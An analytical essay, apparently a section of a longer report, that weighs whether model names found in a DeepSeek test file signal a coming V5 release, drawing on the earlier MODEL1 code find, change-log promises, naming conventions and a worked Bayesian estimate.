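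DeepSeek can switch all these programs at once only by reusing a name that they already send. It has done this repeatedly with `deepseek-chat`, which its change log shows was used for eleven successive models between May 2024 and April 2026. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek moved the name from V2.5 to V3, a new generation, and developers did not have to change their programs. DeepSeek could do the same with `deepseek-flash`, which has no generation number. If it assigned a V5 model to that name, a program that already used the name would reach V5 with its next request, even if the program had never requested a model list.

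## How earlier names found in code and documentation turned out

The closest precedent for the V5 names is `MODEL1`, which developers found in DeepSeek's public code in January 2026. The press soon linked it to V4, the company's next large model. That was almost certainly right, but the release date in the same articles was wrong by more than two months. DeepSeek's change log and announcements contain other names and remarks that pointed to unreleased products, not all of which came out.

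### MODEL1 in the FlashMLA code

The name was in FlashMLA, DeepSeek's library of routines for a calculation called attention. When a model writes the clock page, it has to keep track of the user's request and the code it has already written. It stores a set of numbers for every earlier token in the key-value cache, and before it writes the next token, it uses attention to work out which stored entries matter most. Attention takes a lot of memory and computing time in long conversations, so DeepSeek writes routines designed for particular Nvidia chips.

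*DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (Gülen, 2026) reported on 21 January that `MODEL1` appeared 28 times across 114 files. Since 28 mentions can appear in at most 28 files, 114 is probably the number of files in the repository or the update.

Hugging Face's copy of one FlashMLA file, *flash-mla / csrc /params.h*, defines two model types, `V32` and `MODEL1`, so that the routines can treat them differently. `V32` stands for V3.2, DeepSeek's newest model at the time. According to TechNode, developers saw differences between the two in cache layout, sparse processing and FP8 decoding. In sparse processing, the model reads only some of the stored entries. FP8 is a number format that uses one byte per number, which saves memory but loses some precision.

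PaperAgent's *Inside DeepSeek's FlashMLA Update* gives the layout's size as 656 bytes per entry for V3.2 and 576 for MODEL1. (The parts it lists for V3.2, 128, 16 and 128 bytes, add up to only 272. The total would be right if the first part were 512 bytes.) Data Party THU, in *What DeepSeek's Secret "Model1" Reveals About the Upcoming V4 LLM*, found that the routines also process a different number of values for each token, 576 for V3.2 and 512 for MODEL1. The two uses of 576 are easy to confuse, since it is a count of values for V3.2 and a count of bytes for MODEL1.

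### Why working code says more than a name

The Harness test would work with any word in place of `deepseek-v5`, but the MODEL1 routines depend on the details of a model's design. A routine written for 576 numbers per token would read part of the next token's entry and produce nonsense if the model stored only 512. Whoever wrote the routines had to know how many numbers the model stores, in what order and in which format.

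Such code also takes a lot of work, which a company has little reason to do for a model it doesn't intend to train. Data Party THU quoted speeds from the library's documentation, including about 350 trillion operations per second for sparse attention on Nvidia's B200 chip, with a note that the routine was not fully optimised. Engineers had run this code on real hardware and planned to improve it.

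The name "MODEL1" includes no generation number and no hint of size or purpose, so whatever developers learned about the model came from the surrounding code. The V5 names do include a generation number, but the test contains nothing about the models' design.

Attention routines require a design but no trained weights, so DeepSeek could have written them before, during or after training. The company could also have dropped the design if the results were disappointing. In January 2026, a careful reader could have concluded that DeepSeek was working seriously on a model with a new kind of attention, but the code gave no reason to expect the model in any particular month.

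### What people expected, and what came

Reports in January said V4 was expected in mid-February, around the Lunar New Year. TechNode's article shows that this date came from reporting about DeepSeek's plans that preceded the find in FlashMLA. Articles then mentioned the two together, so a reader could easily take the code as support for the date.

DeepSeek released the V4 preview on 24 April, 93 days after the reports of 21 January and 66 days after the Lunar New Year on 17 February. Someone who had planned for a four-week wait had to wait more than three times as long. The official versions of V4-Flash and V4-Pro came 191 and 204 days after the reports, respectively, so the length of the delay depends on whether the preview or the official release counts as the outcome.

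The forecasts about V4's features were more accurate when they came from the code. Developers had read the MODEL1 code as a sign of a restructuring to save memory and computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes such a restructuring, a new hybrid attention design that stores earlier text in compressed form. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needs, and 27 percent of the computation for each new token.

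Other forecasts were based on DeepSeek's research papers. Two recent papers had described mHC, a method for keeping the connections between a model's layers stable, and Engram, a memory module that lets a model look up basic facts instead of recomputing them. TechNode reported speculation that both might be in the next model, and Gülen wrote that V4 was expected to include Engram. The technical report lists mHC, but not Engram, among V4's main upgrades.

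DeepSeek did adopt Engram, as people had expected, but in a different model. It arrived in September with V4.1-Flash, 232 days after the January reports. V4.1-Flash has 196 billion Engram parameters in addition to those in its main network, according to DeepSeek's technical report on the model. Data Party THU had also misunderstood Engram, describing it as a technique for distributed storage or cache compression. It had taken the term from community discussions, while its better points came from the code.

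The least successful forecast was about performance. Gülen repeated a report, based on tests by DeepSeek employees, that V4 might beat models from Anthropic and OpenAI on coding benchmarks. In April, DeepSeek placed V4-Pro slightly behind the leading closed models on public agent benchmarks. In DeepSeek's internal agent tests, V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 before people could use V4.

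### Was MODEL1 really V4?

Without a comment from DeepSeek, the identification rests on the order of releases and on a comparison of code.

DeepSeek's change log contains no new model between V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and V4 on 24 April 2026. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* pointed out that V4 was the company's first new architecture since V3. V3.1, V3.2 and both versions of R1 had used the V3 design. A separate architecture in preparation in January therefore fits V4 and none of the models before it.

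The code is better evidence because it can be compared in detail. After the release, the vLLM developers published their code for running V4, which calls FlashMLA for the attention step.

| Feature | V3.2 | MODEL1 in January | V4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token in the attention routine | 576 | 512 | 512 |
| Bytes per cache entry | 656 | 576 | 584, including 8 for scaling factors and padding |
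| Parameters for a second cache | Not reported | `extra_k_cache`, `extra_indices_in_kvcache` | The same two |

The byte counts for MODEL1 and V4 differ by 8. According to tom-jerr's notes in *DeepseekV4*, a V4 entry has 448 one-byte numbers and 64 two-byte numbers, which take up 576 bytes. The remaining 8 bytes hold the scaling factors that a program needs to convert the one-byte numbers back to their proper size, plus one byte of padding. PaperAgent probably left these 8 bytes out of its total for MODEL1. A comment in vLLM's V4 code also gives 576 as the alignment that FlashMLA requires, meaning that the program reserves cache memory in multiples of 576 bytes.

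The second cache is the most convincing match, because a model that stored all its text in the same way would have no use for one. In January, PaperAgent listed the two extra parameters and noted that the update had removed the label "MODEL1-specific" from them, but could not say what they were for. Their purpose is clear from V4's design. vLLM explained after the release that V4 keeps the latest 128 tokens in full and compresses older text, by a factor of about 4 in some layers and about 128 in others. The vLLM code passes the recent tokens to FlashMLA as the normal cache and the compressed text as the extra one.

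Another parameter, `topk_length`, links MODEL1 to V4. The Chinese chip maker Moore Threads adapted FlashMLA to its own hardware, and its *Source code for mate.flashmla* describes `topk_length` as a parameter for MODEL1. The V4 code in vLLM uses a parameter with the same name when it calls the attention routine.

MODEL1 was therefore very likely the working name for V4's design, although the code doesn't rule out an earlier experiment whose attention DeepSeek then reused in V4. The name seems to refer to the design more than to any one product, because V4-Pro and V4-Flash have the same kind of attention. One name in the code was followed by two models in the API, so the number of names in a repository is a poor guide to how many models will be released.

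No product called MODEL1 ever appeared, so anyone who checked the find by searching the change log for that name would have counted it as a failure.

### "To be released soon"

On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek published test results for the official V4-Flash in its change log. A note on the testing method, placed under the results, mentioned that some tests had used "DeepSeek Harness minimal mode (to be released soon)". Harness came out 13 days later.

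The same entry ended with the statement that the official V4-Pro would "follow soon", and it also came out 13 days later. Because DeepSeek released the two products together, they are little more than one example of how the company uses "soon".

The note about Harness is much stronger evidence than a name in a test, because DeepSeek had already used the software to produce the published scores and wrote that it would release it. On 31 July, a reader had to guess only the release date.

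### A promised model that has not appeared

V4.1-Pro shows that a model named in an official announcement can also remain unreleased for some time. When DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September, it called the model the smallest in a new family and said that the planned rerouting of V4-Pro requests would last "until V4.1-Pro launches".

V4.1-Pro had not appeared in the change log by 13 November, 64 days after the announcement. The announcement gave no release date, so DeepSeek has not missed one. Still, the case shows that a name is little guide to when a model will be released, even when the name comes from the company and clearly refers to a real model.

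DeepSeek also dropped the plan behind the name. It kept V4-Pro in service, which left no gap for V4.1-Pro to fill. DeepSeek explains this decision in the change log under 10 September, the day it announced that V4-Pro would be withdrawn on 14 September, so it must have revised the entry later without changing the date. The log doesn't mention the planned withdrawal, so readers need both documents to learn that DeepSeek reversed its decision.

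Unlike GitHub repositories, live web pages such as change logs usually have no public history. Anyone who finds an unreleased name on a web page should immediately save a dated copy as evidence, preferably with an independent web archive.

### Names that suggest a later version

DeepSeek sometimes releases a model under a name that suggests a finished version will follow. It released V3.2-Exp (short for "experimental") on 29 September 2025 and V3.2 on 1 December, 63 days later. It released previews of V4 in April 2026, then the official version of Flash after 98 days and of Pro after 111 days.

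DeepSeek released the experimental image-reading model V4-Flash-Vision-Exp on 21 August 2026 and replaced it 20 days later with V4.1-Flash, a regular product that also reads images. It did not release a finished model under the name V4-Flash-Vision, which would have been due towards the end of October if DeepSeek had followed the same schedule as for V3.2-Exp.

These cases involve models that were already in use, rather than names found only in code. They still show that DeepSeek changes its naming plans even for models that customers can call, and a name that exists only in a file is easier to change.

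### Version names that contain a date

Some of DeepSeek's version names end in four digits for the month and day. For example, China's National Supercomputing Internet offered the official V4-Pro as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 the day after its release, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek V4 Pro official version, Harness go live*. The change log contains nine more such names, from DeepSeek-V2-0517 in May 2024 to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 in October 2026. In all ten cases, the digits match the date of the log entry for the release.

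A name like V4-Pro-0813 would be a good clue to the release date if it appeared on DeepSeek's pricing page or in the model list a few days early. But it may give no advance notice, because DeepSeek could add the digits on the day of release. The Global Times report, for example, came out when V4-Pro-0813 was already available.

The digits are also useful because they tie a name to one version, whereas `deepseek-v4-pro` has pointed to both the preview and the official model. A screenshot of the short name doesn't show which one a user would have reached.

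### How long the products took

The table puts the cases in order of the kind of evidence, starting with the one that is most like the V5 find.

| Place and kind of text | Date | What it suggested | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashMLA repository, working code | Reported 21 January 2026 | V4 in mid-February | V4 preview on 24 April | 93 days |
| Announcement, named model | 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Pro, no date | Not in the change log by 13 November | More than 64 days |
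| Change log, note on tests | 31 July 2026 | Harness "soon" | Harness 0.1 on 13 August | 13 days |
| Change log, statement | 31 July 2026 | Official V4-Pro "soon" | Released on 13 August | 13 days |
| API, experimental model | 29 September 2025 | A finished V3.2 | V3.2 on 1 December | 63 days |
| API, previews | 24 April 2026 | Official V4-Flash and V4-Pro | Released on 31 July and 13 August | 98 and 111 days |
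| API, experimental model | 21 August 2026 | A finished V4-Flash-Vision | Retired on 10 September | Never released under that name |
| Version name with a date | 14 August 2026 | Release on 13 August | Already released | None |

The shortest waits followed statements that a release was near. All other waits lasted at least two months, including those for models that people could already try. An average would be misleading because the cases are so different and V4.1-Pro has no final figure yet. Leaving V4.1-Pro out would make the average too short, because the calculation would exclude a slow product until its release.

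The V5 names come from an automated test, and none of the names in the table do. MODEL1 also appeared in a public repository and received similar attention, but the Harness test contains nothing like the routines that made MODEL1 informative. The 93 days are therefore no guide to when a V5 might appear. All the cases come from one company, and a company with stricter rules about what its engineers publish would have a different record.

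### Why successful finds are easier to remember

Selection bias probably also makes leaks look more reliable in this record than they are, because names that led to a release are easier to find than names that didn't. MODEL1 is easy to find today because V4 came out and articles about V4 renewed interest in the earlier code. If DeepSeek had abandoned the design in March, few people would have written about it again.

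A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose developers find 40 unknown model names in public code over a few years. Ten belong to models that companies later release, and the other 30 are test input, abandoned plans or jokes. People remember nine of the ten successes, because each release brings the old find back into the news, but only three of the 30 failures. Someone looking back would then find nine successes in twelve cases and conclude that 75 percent of such names belong to models that are later released, when the true figure is 25 percent.

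Invented names get attention when they resemble a company's real ones, before anyone knows whether they will match a product. Nobody would write an article about `clock-model-9`, although it has the same function in a test as a name that looks like a future product. The names that resemble real ones are also the most likely to match a product by accident. If an engineer had made up `deepseek-v4` for a test in 2025, the name would have looked like inside knowledge in April 2026. As long as a company keeps numbering its models in order, the next number will usually become a product name, whether or not the person who typed it knew of the company's plans.

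People could declare the MODEL1 find correct on the day V4 was released, but there is also no set date for deciding that a name such as V4.1-Pro was a false lead. Supporters of a forecast without a deadline can always say that the product is still coming. The mid-February date forecast for V4 was more useful because by March everyone could see that it had been wrong.

A fair test would start with the names rather than the products. Someone could download the Harness repository as it stood on a chosen day, which its history allows even for past dates, and list every model name in its tests that DeepSeek's API did not yet offer. After a year, they could check every name on the list, however dull, against the change log. They would have to decide beforehand what counts as a success, because MODEL1 would pass only if a matching design was enough without an identical product name.

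## Whether the names mean that V5 is planned or close to release

People drew three conclusions from the V5 names: that DeepSeek will one day release a model called V5, that it already has one in training or on its schedule, and that a release is near. Even if DeepSeek has planned the model, its release could be years away, or V5 could be a working name that DeepSeek replaces before release, as it apparently did with `MODEL1`.

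DeepSeek numbers its generations in order, so it was already likely in September that it would use the name V5 someday. According to DeepSeek's change log, a V2 model was in service by 17 May 2024, V3 followed on 26 December 2024 and the V4 preview on 24 April 2026. V3 came at least 223 days after V2, and the V4 preview came 484 days after V3. If the wait for V5 fell between those two lengths, the model would come between early December 2026 and late August 2027. Two gaps are too few for a serious forecast, but this estimate doesn't rely on the Harness repository, so the test file matters only if it adds to what was already known.

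### The argument from staged release

Zimubang, in its article on 凤凰网, made the fullest case that the names reflect a real plan. It accepted that placeholders are common in software, but argued that engineers use them to make sure nothing breaks when the real model arrives, whichever version of Harness a user has installed. This precaution would be useful only if V5 were coming, it said, and nobody designs a staged release for a name that isn't on the roadmap. Zimubang also pointed out that any string would have worked as a placeholder, and concluded from DeepSeek's choice of "V5" that the model must be either in training or on the schedule.

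Someone at DeepSeek designed a way to release models in stages, but nothing in the reported code ties it to V5. Harness would treat a model named `clock-model-9` in exactly the same way, so the staged release mechanism does not show that V5 is planned or close to release.

The mechanism would also be useful to DeepSeek if it never released a V5, because the company expects to release other models. Its change log lists six model releases or updates between 24 April and 17 October 2026, and the company had said that another model, V4.1-Pro, was coming. Testing the mechanism requires only names that Harness doesn't recognize.

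Zimubang's point about the choice of string is better, but it doesn't support Zimubang's conclusion. If any string will do, an engineer has little reason to choose carefully, and at a company whose current generation is V4, "v5" is the obvious name for a model that doesn't exist yet. Users on X were also predicting a V5 for mid-September, before the reported date of the commit, so using the name didn't require inside information.

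Still, an engineer who had heard colleagues discuss a V5 would be somewhat more likely to type that name than one who hadn't. It also wouldn't be surprising if DeepSeek had started on the next generation by September. The reports about `MODEL1` came only 51 days after the release of V3.2, and by then DeepSeek's engineers had working code for a new design. The V5 names are therefore some evidence that a V5 is planned, but far too little to justify Zimubang's "must".

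One detail of the test is slight evidence that V5 was not about to launch. The `deepseek-v5` case expects the error `MODEL_UNSUPPORTED`, so it depends on Harness not recognising the name. If DeepSeek launched a model under that identifier and added it to the built-in catalogue, the test could start to fail. Someone who knew that the launch was close would have had a reason to pick another name, just as whoever wrote the test picked a minimum version that Harness won't reach. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the test may use a fixed catalogue of its own, and renaming the model would take a minute.

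### Version 99 as a launch route

Zimubang interpreted `deepseek-v5-next` inconsistently. It first dismissed version 99.0.0 as an unreachable number, then treated the same entry as a route for a V5 whose new architecture or abilities would need a newer client. It concluded from this route and the one for `deepseek-v5-open` that DeepSeek had already thought through how V5 would go online.

Although the version number in the test is a dummy, Harness can require an upgrade for a model, and DeepSeek could one day use that ability for V5 with a sensible minimum such as 0.4.0. But that ability is a general feature of Harness, and the rest of the test entry is a number that the author made up and a name of unknown origin. Zimubang accepted that the author invented the number to make the test work, so it needed a separate reason to believe that the author hadn't invented the name for the same purpose.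 The only reason it gave was its argument about the choice of string.

IT之家 made a milder version of the same mistake when it wrote that DeepSeek had prepared both a "forced update" and a "smooth transition" for V5. The description would be right if it said "for new models" instead.

### How DeepSeek names its models

If the three strings are real identifiers for upcoming models, they should look like DeepSeek's other model identifiers. The change log shows how those identifiers have changed over time.

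| First entry in the change log | Identifier | What the name tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | `deepseek-chat` | Purpose |
| 14 June 2024 | `deepseek-coder` | Purpose |
| 20 January 2025 | `deepseek-reasoner` | Purpose |
| 24 April 2026 | `deepseek-v4-pro`, `deepseek-v4-flash` | Generation and model line |
| 21 August 2026 | `deepseek-v4-flash-vision-exp` | Generation, model line, image input and experimental status |
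| 10 September 2026 | `deepseek-flash` | Model line |

For two years, DeepSeek's identifiers had no generation number. DeepSeek added numbers with V4 and dropped them 139 days later with `deepseek-flash`. That was two weeks before the reported date of the V5 commit, so the newest real identifier at the time had no number. If DeepSeek keeps this style, its next large model may be called `deepseek-pro` in the API, and a V5 may never have a 5 in its identifier.

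The V5 strings don't fit the April style either. DeepSeek gave the V4 models the endings "pro" and "flash". The log contains no plain `deepseek-v4` to match `deepseek-v5`, and no identifier ending in "open" or "next". The endings "open" and "next" describe what the test does with each entry, as one would expect if an engineer wrote the names for the test.

This is decent evidence that the strings are not final API names. It is much weaker evidence about whether a product called V5 is coming, because DeepSeek chooses identifiers and product names separately. DeepSeek has also changed its identifier style twice in 2026 and could do so again.

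The product names are also hard to predict. V4.1-Flash, released in September, had a new architecture, but DeepSeek raised the version number only from 4 to 4.1, not to 5. The October update scored 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 31.2 in September, and DeepSeek didn't raise the number at all.

In its October article on 凤凰网, 快科技 complained about this numbering and suggested that DeepSeek skip the name V4.1-Pro and call its next flagship V5 Pro, partly to leave behind the unhappy memories of the official V4-Pro. If DeepSeek did that, a model already on the way would become V5 just by being renamed. But this was 快科技's marketing idea, and DeepSeek's own documents use the name V4.1-Pro.

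### The larger model that DeepSeek did announce

DeepSeek mentioned V4.1-Pro in the release post for V4.1-Flash and, in September, in its developer documentation. A footnote in *Your First API Call* said that requests for `deepseek-v4-pro` would go to V4.1-Flash "until V4.1 Pro is released in the future". Neither the post nor the footnote gave a release date for V4.1-Pro.

DeepSeek also wrote in the release post that it had designed the new architecture for "scaling to larger models". V4.1-Flash is the smallest model with this architecture. A reader in September could therefore conclude from DeepSeek's statements that it intended to release a larger model in this family and called it V4.1-Pro.

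None of the reports mentions a V4.1-Pro name in the test file, which makes the V5 names harder to read as a list of coming releases. V4.1-Pro was the next large model DeepSeek had announced when Jiang reportedly uploaded the names on 24 September, so it was the natural choice if he wanted to try out Harness on models that were about to launch. However, V4.1-Pro may not need a new identifier. DeepSeek's plan for rerouting requests suggests that `deepseek-v4-pro` would have led to V4.1-Pro once it was ready.

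V4.1-Pro seems not to have come out by late November either. A 23 November copy of the news list on DeepSeek's documentation site includes neither V4.1-Pro nor V5. The list is incomplete, since it omits the official V4-Flash release of 31 July, but DeepSeek is very unlikely to have left out a new flagship.

Some users believed they had already used it. 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), published on 8 November, reported that DeepSeek had begun a grey test of V4.1-Pro, quietly serving the new model to some users before announcing it. The best evidence came from MaxForAI, a developer of the AI agent client LobeHub, who has a private set of 50 test tasks. The V4-Pro of 13 August had passed 24 of them. The model served under the name V4 Pro in November passed 32, and all eight additional passes were on hard tasks.

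The two versions did about equally well when they had to solve a task only once in several attempts. The gap appeared when they had to solve it three times in a row, and 快科技 concluded that luck could not explain the difference. Repeated runs do reduce the role of luck, but 50 tasks from one tester is still a small sample. The difference also might not come from a new model, since extra post-training or changed server settings could make an existing model more reliable at much the same tasks.

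Whatever the tester was using, DeepSeek had put it behind an existing name. A user could find it by measuring the answers, but not by reading test files in Harness. DeepSeek could do much of its testing this way, so an absence of new identifiers would be poor evidence against a coming release, just as their presence is poor evidence for one.

### The forecasts and what happened

Rumours about V5 were circulating before the names were found. CometAPI's *DeepSeek V5* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells access to many AI models, collected claims from X that DeepSeek was aiming to release V5 "next week", in mid-September. The posts described a completely new architecture, performance at the level of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and much lower running costs. On 10 September, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which had a new architecture and lower prices. CometAPI doesn't date the posts, but if they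 came from the first days of September, they may have been a garbled account of V4.1-Flash by people who guessed the wrong name.

After developers noticed the test file, November became the favourite month for a release. In an article on 28 October, 快科技 ruled out October and thought that DeepSeek might replace both Pro and Flash with V5 models in mid-November. Its main reasons were that the Flash model was too recent to replace immediately and that a joint release would clear up the confusing names. CometAPI, which sells access to new models and so benefits from interest in them, reported on 1 November that November was the most commonly cited month, but it described the identifiers as mock data and any particular day as a rumour.

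Neither outlet had a source inside DeepSeek for the date. They estimated it from the usual interval between releases and from the impression that the code for launching V5 was ready. But that code can launch any model, and it had been just as ready since September, although people did not read it until the end of October.

Eleven days after its V5 forecast, 快科技 passed on hopeful reports about a different model. Its November article on the grey test said V4.1-Pro might come out within the following week, close to the three-month anniversary of the official V4-Pro. On the anniversary, 13 November, DeepSeek published the set of new functions for developers but no model.

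DeepSeek had not released V5 by the end of November. In its DeepInfer announcement of 1 December, the company said the software was handling large-scale user traffic for V4.1-Flash, according to IT之家. This shows which model DeepSeek was running in production at that point, but it isn't much of a guide to when V5 will arrive, because a company can publish figures about its current model a week before it launches the next one. CometAPI also cited a Bank of America forecast, made before the names were found, that pointed to a release in the second half of 2026. That forecast could still prove correct if V5 is released by 31 December.

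DeepSeek models often miss their predicted release dates, even when the prediction has better sources than a test file. According to *The February Model Blitz* (Jordamøn, 2026), the mistaken mid-February date for V4 reportedly came from people with direct knowledge of the project.

The early-November report about training V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips is better evidence of a plan than the test file. But Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* (2026) relays that DeepSeek was still choosing the training hardware, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) says the possible move to full training on these chips would come in 2027. If this is right, DeepSeek has planned a V5 but can't release it in 2026, and Jiang typed the names before the main training began.

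Anyone forecasting a V5 release will also need to specify what counts as a release. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that makes public downloads of its advanced models depend on a risk assessment. As Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains, approval to offer a model through the website or the API does not automatically allow DeepSeek to publish the weights. DeepSeek could therefore offer a V5 to paying developers without letting anyone download it. The policy does not single out any model.

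### How far a find should move an estimate

A calculation with illustrative numbers helps show how much someone could have learned from the names in October.

Suppose outsiders watch a company like DeepSeek for 1,000 months, and in 100 of them the company is within a month of releasing its next generation. Without other evidence, the chance of a release within a month is 10 percent. Suppose also that the watchers find the next generation's name in a test file in 10 percent of the other 900 months. That makes 90 finds that are not followed by a release within a month.

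If such a find is 1.5 times as likely when a release is near, it happens in 15 of the 100 months before a release. A release then soon follows 15 of the watchers' 105 finds, or about 14 percent. If the find is five times as likely, it happens in 50 of those 100 months, and a release soon follows 50 of 140 finds, or about 36 percent.

These results depend only on the ratio, 1.5 or 5, and the chance before the find, so the assumption that 10 percent of ordinary months produce a find doesn't affect them. The calculation is shorter with odds. A chance of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 9, or 14 percent, and multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 9, or 36 percent.

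The same sum can be done for the other conclusions that people drew from the names, with a different starting point for each.

| Claim | Before the find | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek will one day use the name V5 | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| A V5 is in training or scheduled | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| A release is less than a month away | 10% | 14% | 36% |

Even with the higher ratio, someone who starts with these estimates should think a release within a month is less likely than not. The ratio would have had to be above 9 for the headlines about V5's imminent release to have an even chance of being right.

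### The ratio a test fixture deserves

For a release within a month, the ratio should be close to 1, and 1.5 is a high estimate. It could be a little above 1 because a team preparing a launch has more reason to work on how Harness handles new models, and its engineers hear the new name more often, so they may type it without thinking.

But almost everything else about the find would be about as likely in a month when no launch was near. Harness needs tests for unfamiliar models all year round, and anyone could guess that V5 would follow V4. As TechNode observed, the entries contain no specifications or schedule, so nothing in them required knowledge of a nearly finished model. Secrecy may even lower the ratio, because a company weeks away from a major launch has good reason to keep the product's real name out of a public repository but no reason to hide a made-up one.

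A ratio of 5 would mean that engineers write the next generation's name into tests mostly when a launch is close. I know of no evidence for that, and the way programmers choose test input makes it implausible. A much higher ratio would be fair if DeepSeek's server sent a model list containing a V5 entry with a context length and effort levels, or if its pricing page listed a V5 price, because people rarely prepare those for a model that doesn't exist.

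A somewhat higher ratio, perhaps up to 2, is defensible for the claim that DeepSeek is training a V5 or has one scheduled. Engineers can talk about the next generation for a year or more before its release, so the name is on their minds all that time. Starting from the illustrative 60 percent, a ratio of 2 gives 75 percent. That is a real increase, but not enough to convince someone who thought a V5 unlikely beforehand.

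The commit date also matters, because a name stays in a test file until someone removes it. Any evidence the V5 lines gave of an approaching launch dates from the day they became public. If that was 24 September, more than a month had passed without a V5 release by the time developers noticed the names on 28 October.

Readers can also easily count the find more than once, because the articles by 快科技, IT之家 and Zimubang all describe the same few lines of code. Applying the ratio of 1.5 for each article would raise an estimate of 10 percent to 27 percent instead of 14.

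No V5 appeared in the month after 28 October. This doesn't settle which ratio was right, because the reader who arrived at 36 percent had still given that outcome a 64 percent chance. The reader who stopped at 14 percent had given it 86 percent, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.3.
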